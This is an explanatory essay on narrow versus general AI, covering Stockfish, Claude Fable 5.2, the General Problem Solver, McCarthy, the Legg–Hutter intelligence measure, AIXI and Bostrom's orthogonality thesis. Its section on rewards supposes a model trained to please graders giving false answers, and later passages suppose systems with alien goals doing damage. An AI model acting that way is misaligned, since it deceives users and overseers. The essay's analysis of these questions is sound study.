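# Narrow and general AI, and why broad ability does not imply human motives

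## What "narrow", "general" and "motive" mean

Researchers call an AI system narrow if it can do only one task or a few related ones, and general if it can do, or learn to do, many kinds of task. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, though definitions differ. A system's motives are what it tends to pursue, and they are separate from the breadth of its abilities. People can easily assume that broad ability comes with fears, ambitions and attachments, because humans have both and were for a long time the only example of broad ability.

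### A chess engine and an assistant

Stockfish is a free chess program developed by volunteers. Like other engines, it combines a search, which works through candidate moves and the replies to them, with an evaluator, which scores each resulting position in hundredths of a pawn. It outputs a move, a score and the line of best play for both sides. The Stockfish team describes version 18 as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and on the best machines it can search over 500 million positions a second. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo rating points. A 44-point gain means an expected score of about 56% against the previous version, counting a draw as half a win.

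The program only plays chess and its close variants. If a user enters an invalid board position, version 19 prints an error message and shuts down. The program also cannot explain in words why a move is good. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls such engines "silent experts".

Claude Fable 5.2, an AI assistant from Anthropic, has almost the opposite profile. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists software projects that run for days, financial analysis, formalizing mathematical proofs, designing hardware components and controlling robots. The company reports that the model, when it can use tools, scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects. It also reports 89.3% on a test of operating a computer, 64.9% on a robotics simulator and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of knowledge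 work. The model's range is very wide, but it still fails often in some areas.

Claude can play chess at about the level of an ordinary club player. On chessbenchllm's public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, Fable 5.2 has a rating of 1867 from only 11 games, with a 95% interval of 1637 to 2098. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 1996 from 61 games. About one in 55 of Fable's first attempts at a move was illegal, an error that a program choosing legal moves at random never makes. These ratings are rough. The leaderboard puts an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1587 at its high-effort setting, while Bhaskar and colleagues estimate 2071 for it and compare their estimates with ratings for a faster form of the game. Both numbers are far below the 2730 they give for the median grandmaster, and grandmasters lose to the chess program Stockfish. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test for language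 models built by the research group Epoch AI, used Stockfish's choice of move as the answer key.

### Breadth and level of performance

The comparison has to measure both how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does each one. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the science writer George Musser observes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they could barely write a coherent text. A system can improve on one measure without improving on the other, as Stockfish did when it gained its 44 points without learning any new kind of task.

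Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. He said others mean something else, such as machine consciousness. Agüera y Arcas thinks AI became general with language models. Their training task, predicting the next word, looks as narrow as chess, but doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Users can then ask the trained model to do an open-ended range of tasks.

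Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, disagrees. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet and would learn better than a current model from far less text. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, similarly defines generality as the capacity to learn new skills efficiently and to carry knowledge from one setting to another without retraining for each task.

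Agüera y Arcas and Bach could accept every test result about Fable 5.2 and still disagree about whether it is general, because Agüera y Arcas counts the tasks a system can already do and Bach asks how efficiently it can learn new ones. Fable 5.2 can clearly do a broad range of tasks, but how efficiently such models learn is much more open to dispute. Generality comes in degrees under either definition. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, language models are fairly general because the domain of text is large, and future systems could be considerably more general than humans. Researchers have tried to make this idea precise with formal definitions of intelligence and graded scales of AGI.

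### A method, a trained system, a collection

The word "general" can also describe a learning method, a single trained system, or a collection of systems that work together, and a claim that is true of one can be false of the others.

QUEEN, a chess model built by Bhaskar and colleagues, is a good example of a general method producing a narrow system. The researchers combined Leela, an expert chess network that produces no language, with a small general-purpose language model that had almost no knowledge of chess. They froze both networks and trained connections between them by having the combined model answer questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a given file or which could give check, and later the same questions about the position up to eight moves ahead. The model then went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, it explained a position and named three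 promising moves, examined the positions after those moves, and merged what it found into a better explanation. The researchers then trained it on that explanation. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster, and it explains its moves in English.

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the same recipe would work in other games, in robotics and in computer use, wherever someone can supply a silent expert. They tried it only on chess, so this is a conjecture, though a reasonable one. Even if they are right, QUEEN itself will not control a robot arm. A developer would have to run the recipe again with a different expert, which would produce a second system. Claude Fable 5.2 is general in a stronger sense, because one trained network both writes software and analyses accounts.

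The terms are also harder to apply when several systems work together. A language model can call on other programs where it is weak, as Musser notes, and developers commonly wrap a model in a loop that plans, uses tools and keeps notes in an external memory. An assistant with access to Stockfish could play better chess than any human without any change to the assistant itself. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, each working on a piece of a larger job. A single product name may also cover several trained systems. In most Claude applications, when a safeguard flags a question about biology or cybersecurity, the software passes it to a less capable Claude model, so someone who tests "Fable 5.2" on biology through the ordinary application may be measuring the less capable model instead.

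Motives should also be attributed to the right thing. A trained system might pursue something, but the recipe used to train it does not. A collection could also move steadily towards an outcome that none of its components is disposed to bring about, as a market can.

### Pre-training and post-training

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then usually train further to act as an assistant. In the first phase, pre-training, they give the network an enormous number of documents and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this teaches the network more than grammar. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, the network needs some version of the procedure for multiplication.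 To continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it needs some model of what each of them knows and wants. The resulting network, called a base model, can already serve as a crude assistant. A developer writes the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's lines because those are the likely continuation. In the second phase, post-training, developers run many such dialogues and adjust the parameters again to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely.

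According to its system card for Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, Anthropic trained the model on public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. It then post-trained the model towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer post, the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the company expects it to keep growing.

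Marks and colleagues use "persona" to mean a character, with traits and apparent goals, that a language model can enact. They think a base model can enact a vast range of personas, and that post-training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is.

### Agents, rewards, goals and motives

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment over time. Stockfish barely fits this definition, because its environment is a chessboard and it acts only for the length of a single game. Claude fits it much better when it works for days on a software project than when it answers one question.

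Reward is the number that a training process or an environment assigns to behaviour, and learning tends to increase it. Reward acts on a system's parameters, so the fact that training rewarded a behaviour does not establish that the system wants it. Which disposition results is an empirical question. Suppose graders give high scores to helpful answers. The resulting model might be disposed to help users, to win the graders' approval, or to write whatever a helpful character would write. If the training examples do not separate these dispositions, all three earn the same reward. They would then produce different behaviour only in situations that training left out, such as one where a false answer would please the grader but a true one would help the user.

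A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. In chess, checkmate is a final goal and winning the opponent's queen is an instrumental one. A conflict between goals shows which is final, because the agent gives up the instrumental one. For example, a strong engine will sacrifice its own queen if doing so forces mate.

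A motive is whatever disposes a system to pursue some outcomes over others. It doesn't require feelings or consciousness, so Stockfish has a motive, since it reliably picks moves that lead to winning positions. A human-like motive is one that resembles human drives, emotions or values, and Stockfish shows no sign of one. People who want to win at chess generally also want to keep playing, but Stockfish 19 will end its own process over one malformed command, however good its position.

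Some writers include motives in the definition of general intelligence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), a self-published monograph, ranks AI systems in stages and reserves the name "general" for those that form their own goals. A system that could do every human job, but only when told to, would then not count as general, and all general systems would have their own goals by definition. The definitions from IEEE and the Alignment Forum do not mention goals. They seem better for studying whether broad ability brings motives, because they leave that question open to evidence.

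### Two inferences from ability and motive

Marks and colleagues describe three ways people picture an AI assistant: as a shallow, rigid program, as an alien creature with its own learned goals, and as something like a digital human. The first of two common inferences fits the digital human, and the second fits the rigid program.

Inferring motives from abilities works well enough between people, because they share a biology and a history. Applying the same inference to machines requires the further premise that human abilities cannot occur without human motives. Calculators and chess engines are weak counterexamples, since a defender can say that only narrow abilities occur without such motives. Language models are a harder case. They learned from human writing, and a network that predicts what an ambitious character will do must in some way represent that ambition. But it can represent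 the ambition without having it, just as a novelist can write about a murderer without sharing the murderer's wishes. Marks and colleagues therefore treat it as fraught to ascribe goals to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the characters it writes. This distinction is clear for a short story but less satisfactory when the character is also running software tools.

*It has no human motives, so it is harmless.* This inference rests on the unstated premise that harm comes only from motives like malice, greed or the fear of death, and only when the machine itself has them. The second half is false because a person can supply the malice. Anthropic limits what Fable 5.2 will do in biology and cybersecurity on the grounds that people could misuse it to build weapons or mount large attacks, and that danger would remain even if the model had no motives at all. The first half is more contentious.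 A system could have a motive in the thin sense, pursue an outcome that no human would care about, and do damage along the way. This is the alien case in Marks and colleagues' list, and both inferences leave it out.

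## From the General Problem Solver to a formula for general intelligence, 1957–2007

The founders of artificial intelligence wanted general machines from the start. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The computers of the time had at most a few tens of kilobytes of memory and almost no way to sense or move anything. Researchers therefore turned to games, logic and algebra, where a person could type in a problem and read the answer off a printer, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018). Their results were often very narrow, but Brooks maintains that general human intelligence remained the whole field's goal.

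### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. It grew out of the Logic Theory Machine, their earlier program for proving theorems in elementary logic. They hoped GPS would handle a wide range of tasks, and also used it as a model of how people solve problems. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) outlined the design, and *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) described one version down to its subroutines.

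The General Problem Solver (GPS) uses a method called means-ends analysis. It compares the present state of a problem with the desired state and picks out a difference between them. It then selects an operator, or permitted move, from a table of those that can reduce each kind of difference, and tries to apply it. If the operator does not fit the present state, GPS creates a subgoal of changing the state until the operator fits, and works on that subgoal in the same way.

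Newell's guide follows GPS through a small logic problem, turning R·(−P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R. The dot means "and", ∨ means "or", − means "not" and ⊃ means "if … then", so the program has to get from "R, and if not P then Q" to "Q or P, and R".

1. GPS compares the two expressions and finds R on the left in one and on the right in the other. Its table points to a rule, R1, that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Applying R1 gives (−P ⊃ Q)·R.
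2. R is now in the right place, so GPS compares −P ⊃ Q with Q ∨ P. One has an "if" where the other has an "or". GPS first tries R5, a rule for converting between "and" and "or". R5 does not fit, because −P ⊃ Q contains neither. GPS would have to change the "if" before it could use R5, and it rejects that subgoal as no easier than the goal it already has.
3. GPS then tries R6, which turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B". Here A is −P, so the two negations cancel and the result is (P ∨ Q)·R.
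4. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. GPS applies R1 again, gets (Q ∨ P)·R, finds that it is identical to the target, and stops.

A teaching page, *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, reproduces the end of a trace from the program that ran to 16 goals. GPS worked out the order of the moves without help, but people had supplied the rules, the list of differences to look for, and the table matching differences to rules. For example, the person who wrote the table entry linking a wrong connective to rule R6 had already done a good part of the thinking.

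The program's use of memory shows this division. A core of about 4,700 words of storage referred only to objects, operators and differences in the abstract. For each domain, programmers wrote what Newell called a task environment, which took about 2,100 words for logic. To add a domain, they had to supply the operators, the differences and their order of importance, the table of connections, the routines for comparing two objects, the filters for rejecting hopeless moves, and the routines for translating problems into and out of the program's internal format. Newell wrote that this still required "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works".

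The version he described had only one other complete task environment, for a river-crossing puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Boat trips did not fit the format GPS used for rules of logic, so the programmers wrote a special routine to carry them out. For some runs they also replaced the top-level control routine to imitate human subjects, who often forgot earlier positions. Newell thought the new control routine was reasonably general but noted that no one had tried it on any other task. He also discussed trigonometric identities, which the researchers had simulated by hand but not yet run.

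GPS was therefore a general method, and each combination of its core with a task environment was a narrow system. UT Austin's course notes, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, describe the aim as solving problems in a new area "given domain-specific knowledge about that area". The sharing was still an achievement, since more than half of the code for logic also served for the river puzzle. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his later career on the inflexibilities that kept GPS and related programs from becoming a fully general theory of the mind. That work led to Soar, the system he and his colleagues were building in the last decade of his life.

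### McCarthy's missing store of common sense

McCarthy lectured on generality when he received the Turing Award in 1971, but he could not get his thoughts into a form he was willing to publish. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) wrote that the problem of generality was "almost as unsolved as ever". He credited GPS with being the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from any particular domain. He thought it had failed as a general problem solver because most problems do not consist of transforming one expression into another, and because most of the knowledge people need to reach goals does not fit into rules for such transformations.

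McCarthy thought AI lacked a general store of common sense that any program could consult. Such a store would cover what happens when a robot moves an object, what people normally know about their families, and how buying and selling work. No one knew how to build one, and McCarthy called the search for a language to express this knowledge "the key problem of generality in AI".

The obstacle was that common-sense statements have endless exceptions. A programmer who enters the rule that birds can fly must then exclude penguins and dead birds, and a critic can still bring up birds whose feet are set in concrete. From the late 1970s, logicians had ways for a program to assume that a bird flies unless something about the case is abnormal, so programmers no longer had to list every exception in advance. But McCarthy found that people could still think of situations in which any proposed set of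 rules failed. Even "the book is on the table" raises questions about what may lie between the two, or what "on" means in a spacecraft.

The range of behaviours a system could in principle produce is a poor guide to what it will learn to do. McCarthy describes an early experiment by Friedberg, who represented behaviour as computer programs, a format that can express any behaviour a computer can produce. Friedberg's system learned by changing a program at random and testing the result, and it only ever learned to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. McCarthy attributes this to the fact that a small change in behaviour is usually not a small change in the text of a program, so random edits rarely produce useful behaviour.

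McCarthy wanted people to write common sense down as sentences of logic. He admitted that he might be discouraged if researchers who didn't use logic were having significant success with generality. Language models have since met that condition by learning a great deal of common sense from text, without anyone writing axioms.

### Expert systems and Deep Blue

Many of the programs that worked in the meantime avoided the problem. Expert systems stored specialists' knowledge as rules that linked a pattern to an action. They descended from other work by Newell and Simon, which used one goal-seeking mechanism for every kind of problem and changed only the rules. According to McCarthy, expert systems without the rules, called "shells", had proliferated by 1986.

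MYCIN, a medical expert system, used many rules to infer which bacterium was causing an illness from the symptoms and laboratory results. It could not represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body, or any process that takes time. McCarthy illustrates the general limitation with canned food. A sealed container is sterile, by definition, if it has no living bacteria inside. A rule system of this type can apply that definition only by naming particular bacteria one by one, so it cannot infer that heating a sealed can will sterilize it. Accepting such limits allowed the programmer to make the program relatively fast. MYCIN could also work without a representation of what bacteria are, because it addressed one narrow medical problem and its users were doctors.

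In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that a computer can play chess mostly by brute-force search, although the game had long seemed to demand intelligence. They add that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Deep Blue's designers could put all their effort into one fixed set of rules, which is a large part of why the machine was so good at chess and also why it could do nothing else.

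### "Strong AI" is a claim about minds

People often confuse the distinction between narrow and general AI with the one the philosopher John Searle drew in 1980 between "weak" and "strong" AI. Searle used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer would itself have a mind and literally understand things. He rejected strong AI with a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions written in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers are good, but the person understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

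This distinction does not depend on how many things a program can do. A program that truly understood chess would prove strong AI right, even if it could do nothing else and was therefore narrow. If a machine could do every human job by following rules as the person in the room does, it would be general, but Searle would say that it had no mind.

The two distinctions became confused when the inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean roughly what people now call AGI, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, gives two reasons for avoiding that usage. Philosophers already used "strong AI" to mean something else, and its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built a chess computer as strong as Deep Blue.

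### Two origins of "artificial general intelligence"

The term AGI appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about future arms races. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worried that self-copying factories could double a country's arsenal within hours. He thought that machines able to replace human workers and planners would make the danger worse. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any job in industry or war that would otherwise take a human mind. His examples include organizing a mine and planning a battle.

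Gubrud states that such systems need not imitate the brain, be conscious, or have abilities their work does not require. His definition concerns what the machines can replace and leaves out their motives. His fear depends on their lacking some human motives. During the Cold War, he argues, the need for people limited how fast countries could arm, because people get tired, make mistakes and "resist being herded into senseless wars". A fully automated war machine would carry out its orders without delay or resistance, and the hostility would come from the governments giving those orders.

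Hardly anyone in AI noticed the term at the time. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives, and it became the book's title. He liked its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from scores on intelligence tests, but had a reservation about "general", because any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

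Brooks objected to the label "AGI". He argued that by 2018 journalists had come to believe that a new movement was pursuing human-level AI for the first time, although thousands of researchers had been pursuing it for 62 years. He counted only 47 papers in ten years of the AGI community's journal, most of them very theoretical. He is persuasive about the history, but his forecast that AGI was not coming "any time soon" looks much less secure now than it did before language models.

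### The Legg–Hutter measure

Gubrud's definition refers to human brains and human jobs. Legg and Hutter wanted one that could apply to any agent, including an animal, a robot or a program with no resemblance to a person. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to one idea, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a formula:

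Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The terms are as follows.

- π (pi) is the agent. It can be any rule that takes the history so far, meaning all past observations, rewards and actions, and chooses the next action. A person pressing keys would qualify.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It takes the same history and returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and wins money for a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head. An intelligent agent would change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.
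- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total can never exceed 1. An environment can therefore pay more for early success than for late success, and they do not need a separate rule for comparing the two.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense, because a short program can print it. A long random string is complex.
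- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that the formula adds up the results over every computable environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the final score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The formula weights environments because there are infinitely many of them, so it cannot count them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, and intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4 and then gives 58.

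An intelligent choice can still turn out badly, which is one reason to score an agent over many environments. In another of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note, so after 12 rounds any sensible player says yes again. If the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by saying no.

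To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.7 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.7 |
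| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The generalist gets the higher score although the specialist beats it in A. A generalist that earned only 0.5 in every environment would score 0.22, below the specialist's 0.25. The formula combines breadth and level of performance into one number, so a score of 0.25 could belong to a perfect specialist or to a generalist earning about 0.57 in every environment. Goertzel has proposed a formal definition of generality that is separate from the degree of intelligence.

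Deep Blue does far worse than the specialist in the table because the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so chess carries little weight in the measure. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps statistics on which reward followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten this learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments. This ranking sounds reasonable as a measure of generality, which is what Legg and Hutter intended, though it would sound absurd as a judgment of the engineering.

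Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank on their measure. Much of the brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses, so they suggest people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Under Gubrud's definition, by contrast, human performance is the standard a machine has to reach.

The measure also bears on whether generality means having many abilities or acquiring them quickly. Learning speed affects an agent's score, since a slow learner may miss much of the available reward, but the amount of computation it uses does not. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human-level abilities would be no more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. François Chollet later proposed a definition that makes efficient learning much more central.

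### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

The agent that maximizes Υ is called AIXI. Hutter had defined it several years earlier, and he and Legg derived their measure from that work. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains AIXI at length.

AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K). After every observation and reward, it shifts weight from hypotheses that predicted badly to those that predicted well. It then calculates the expected reward of each possible action, taking into account all possible futures under the remaining hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest. In the three-environment example, suppose the first observation rules out A. The remaining weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so AIXI now gives B a probability of two thirds and C one third. It uses these probabilities to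 choose its next action, and repeats the process after the next observation.

No computer can run this procedure in full. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something, and even if the lengths of these programs were known, there would be far too many possible futures to evaluate. Like Friedberg's scheme, AIXI is completely general in principle, but it is much more useful as theory because it precisely defines the best an agent could do when it does not know which environment it is in.

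Υ is the reward an agent can expect across the weighted mixture of environments, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes this expected reward, so it necessarily ranks first. Jan Leike restated the measure in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and remarked that the result is unsurprising.

### Testing the measure

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that no one can compute Υ, since it depends on K. They defend it as a definition rather than a test, and compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. No one can check a sequence for every pattern, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that tests will only approximate it.

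This is a fair defence, but it doesn't help anyone score an actual system. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environment programs at random, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) took up the task and found that building a practical test is "not straightforward". The measure is computable only asymptotically, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value, but there is no way to tell how close it has come.

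The appeal to Occam's razor has also drawn criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the mathematics. If simple environments do not deserve extra weight, the scores are no longer justified, but the informal definition is unaffected.

A more damaging problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Defining K requires choosing a reference machine, which is in effect a programming language. Changing the machine changes any K by no more than a fixed number of bits, because one machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length. That constant is harmless for many purposes, but here each bit of change doubles or halves a weight. Suppose another reference machine gives the three environments complexities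 of 1, 4 and 5 bits, each within one bit of its earlier value. The weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.42, which reverses their order.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as one chose among simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large it can be when the choice is unrestricted. They start with any policy that a computer could carry out, however foolish, and imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure from it, the environment gives zero reward forever, an outcome they call "hell". They then construct a reference machine that assigns this environment almost all of the weight.

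With those weights, AIXI will follow the foolish policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. Experience cannot correct it, because while it follows the policy it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world. Under a different reference machine, this version of AIXI can have an intelligence score arbitrarily close to the minimum. A similar construction can bring any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

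An agent has this weakness because it receives feedback only on the actions it takes. A system that only predicts the next symbol in a sequence receives the correct symbol after each guess, whatever it guessed, so a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors.

The constructions are contrived, since someone has to write the foolish policy into the dogmatic reference machine in advance. The proof gives no reason to think that using two ordinary programming languages as reference machines would lead to very different comparisons of a chess engine and a language model. But it does remove any general guarantee that the comparisons would agree, and researchers who have looked for a uniquely natural reference machine have not found one. Leike's 2016 restatement makes the choice of weights an explicit part of the measure. This seems the right way to read Υ, because it compares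 agents relative to a view about which environments matter most, and a person has to supply that view.

### Reward belongs to the environment

In Legg and Hutter's test, the environment sends the agent rewards along with observations. These rewards, rather than any goals of the agent's own, determine what counts as success. They chose this arrangement because they could not assume that every agent understands language. Similarly, a trainer cannot explain a task to a dog in words, so the trainer gives it food when it does the right thing.

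The same agent can therefore pursue opposite goals. If the coin game rewarded wrong guesses, a highly intelligent agent would learn to guess wrong. The sum includes both environments that reward healing people and environments that reward hurting them, each weighted by the simplicity of its description, regardless of whether the task is worth doing. Υ measures how well an agent pursues whatever reward it meets. The formula has no term for fear, curiosity, affection or survival itself. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

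AIXI has a motive in the thin sense, since by definition it always acts to increase expected reward. The agent in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic example pursues reward exactly as any other version of AIXI does. It differs only in its beliefs about the world, which lead it to keep to a pointless routine that an observer could easily mistake for a sign of habit or dread.

Human motives could even lower a person's score. Someone who refused to be cruel would do worse in environments that reward cruelty than an equally able person without scruples, and Υ would count the refusal as a lack of intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might have abilities it has no desire to use. They set this case aside because, they argue, such intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". This is convenient for a definition, but it means that a low score can reflect either inability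 or unwillingness.

A definition also cannot settle what motives real systems will have. Someone who believes that broad ability always brings human drives could accept the formula and still hold that every high-scoring agent people build will have them. AIXI is a counterexample only to the stronger claim that general intelligence without human motives makes no sense, because it is a precise description of an agent that has general intelligence but no human motives. Stuart Armstrong later used AIXI to argue that intelligence does not determine an agent's goals.

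## Why intelligence does not settle what a system wants: the argument from 2008 on

Nobody can build AIXI, but from 2008 on several philosophers and AI theorists extended the same point to systems that people might build. They argued that we can infer almost nothing about a system's goals from its high intelligence alone.

### Human minds are a poor sample of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a writer on AI risk, drafted a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. The chapter opens with an evolutionary explanation of why people expect machines to have human motives.

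Suppose an instinct needs ten genes to work, and half of the population carries each gene, independently of the others. Only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, and the genes would do little for everyone else. A gene that is useful only in combination with others gives no reliable advantage until those others are common. Complex traits that depend on many genes therefore end up in almost every member of a sexually reproducing species, and individuals differ mainly in details. For example, people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise.

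People share this machinery, so they can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. When they try this on something that isn't human, they still get an answer, with no warning that the method no longer works. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, who told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. Participants still pictured it in strongly human terms, though less so than other participants pictured God in the same stories.

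Yudkowsky also describes old science fiction magazines whose covers showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without considering what an insect would find attractive. An insect that likes hard shells would have no reason to make itself like soft human skin, even if it were advanced enough to do so.

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a blog post by Yudkowsky, argues that humans occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds, and that two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. About two to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits or less, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. One reader accepted that the space is large but objected to Yudkowsky's evidence from biology, a molecular machine that animals,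 plants and bacteria share. The reader noted that sharing the word "the", as all English documents do, does not make *Hamlet* similar to a restaurant menu.

The counting argument is a good reason to distrust any rule about what all intelligent systems want. It is a much weaker guide to the systems people will build, because developers do not pick minds at random. Similarly, people usually write books that make sense, even though most possible sequences of letters are gibberish.

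### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) stated the idea explicitly as the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, orthogonal (at right angles) to each other, and holds that almost every point on the graph is a possible agent. A superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible.

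"Almost" allows for several exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or enough processing power to connect a goal to the way it makes decisions. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself would probably not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only final goals. Instrumental goals depend on intelligence, since an agent has to work out what would help achieve its final goals.

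Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The General Problem Solver had this ability in a very limited form, and there too a person supplied the goal. If "intelligence" included good judgement about what is worth pursuing, the thesis would be false by definition. Bostrom chooses the narrower meaning because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be powerful without such judgement.

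Bostrom illustrates the difference with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather plan for agony on a Tuesday than for the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be extremely good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

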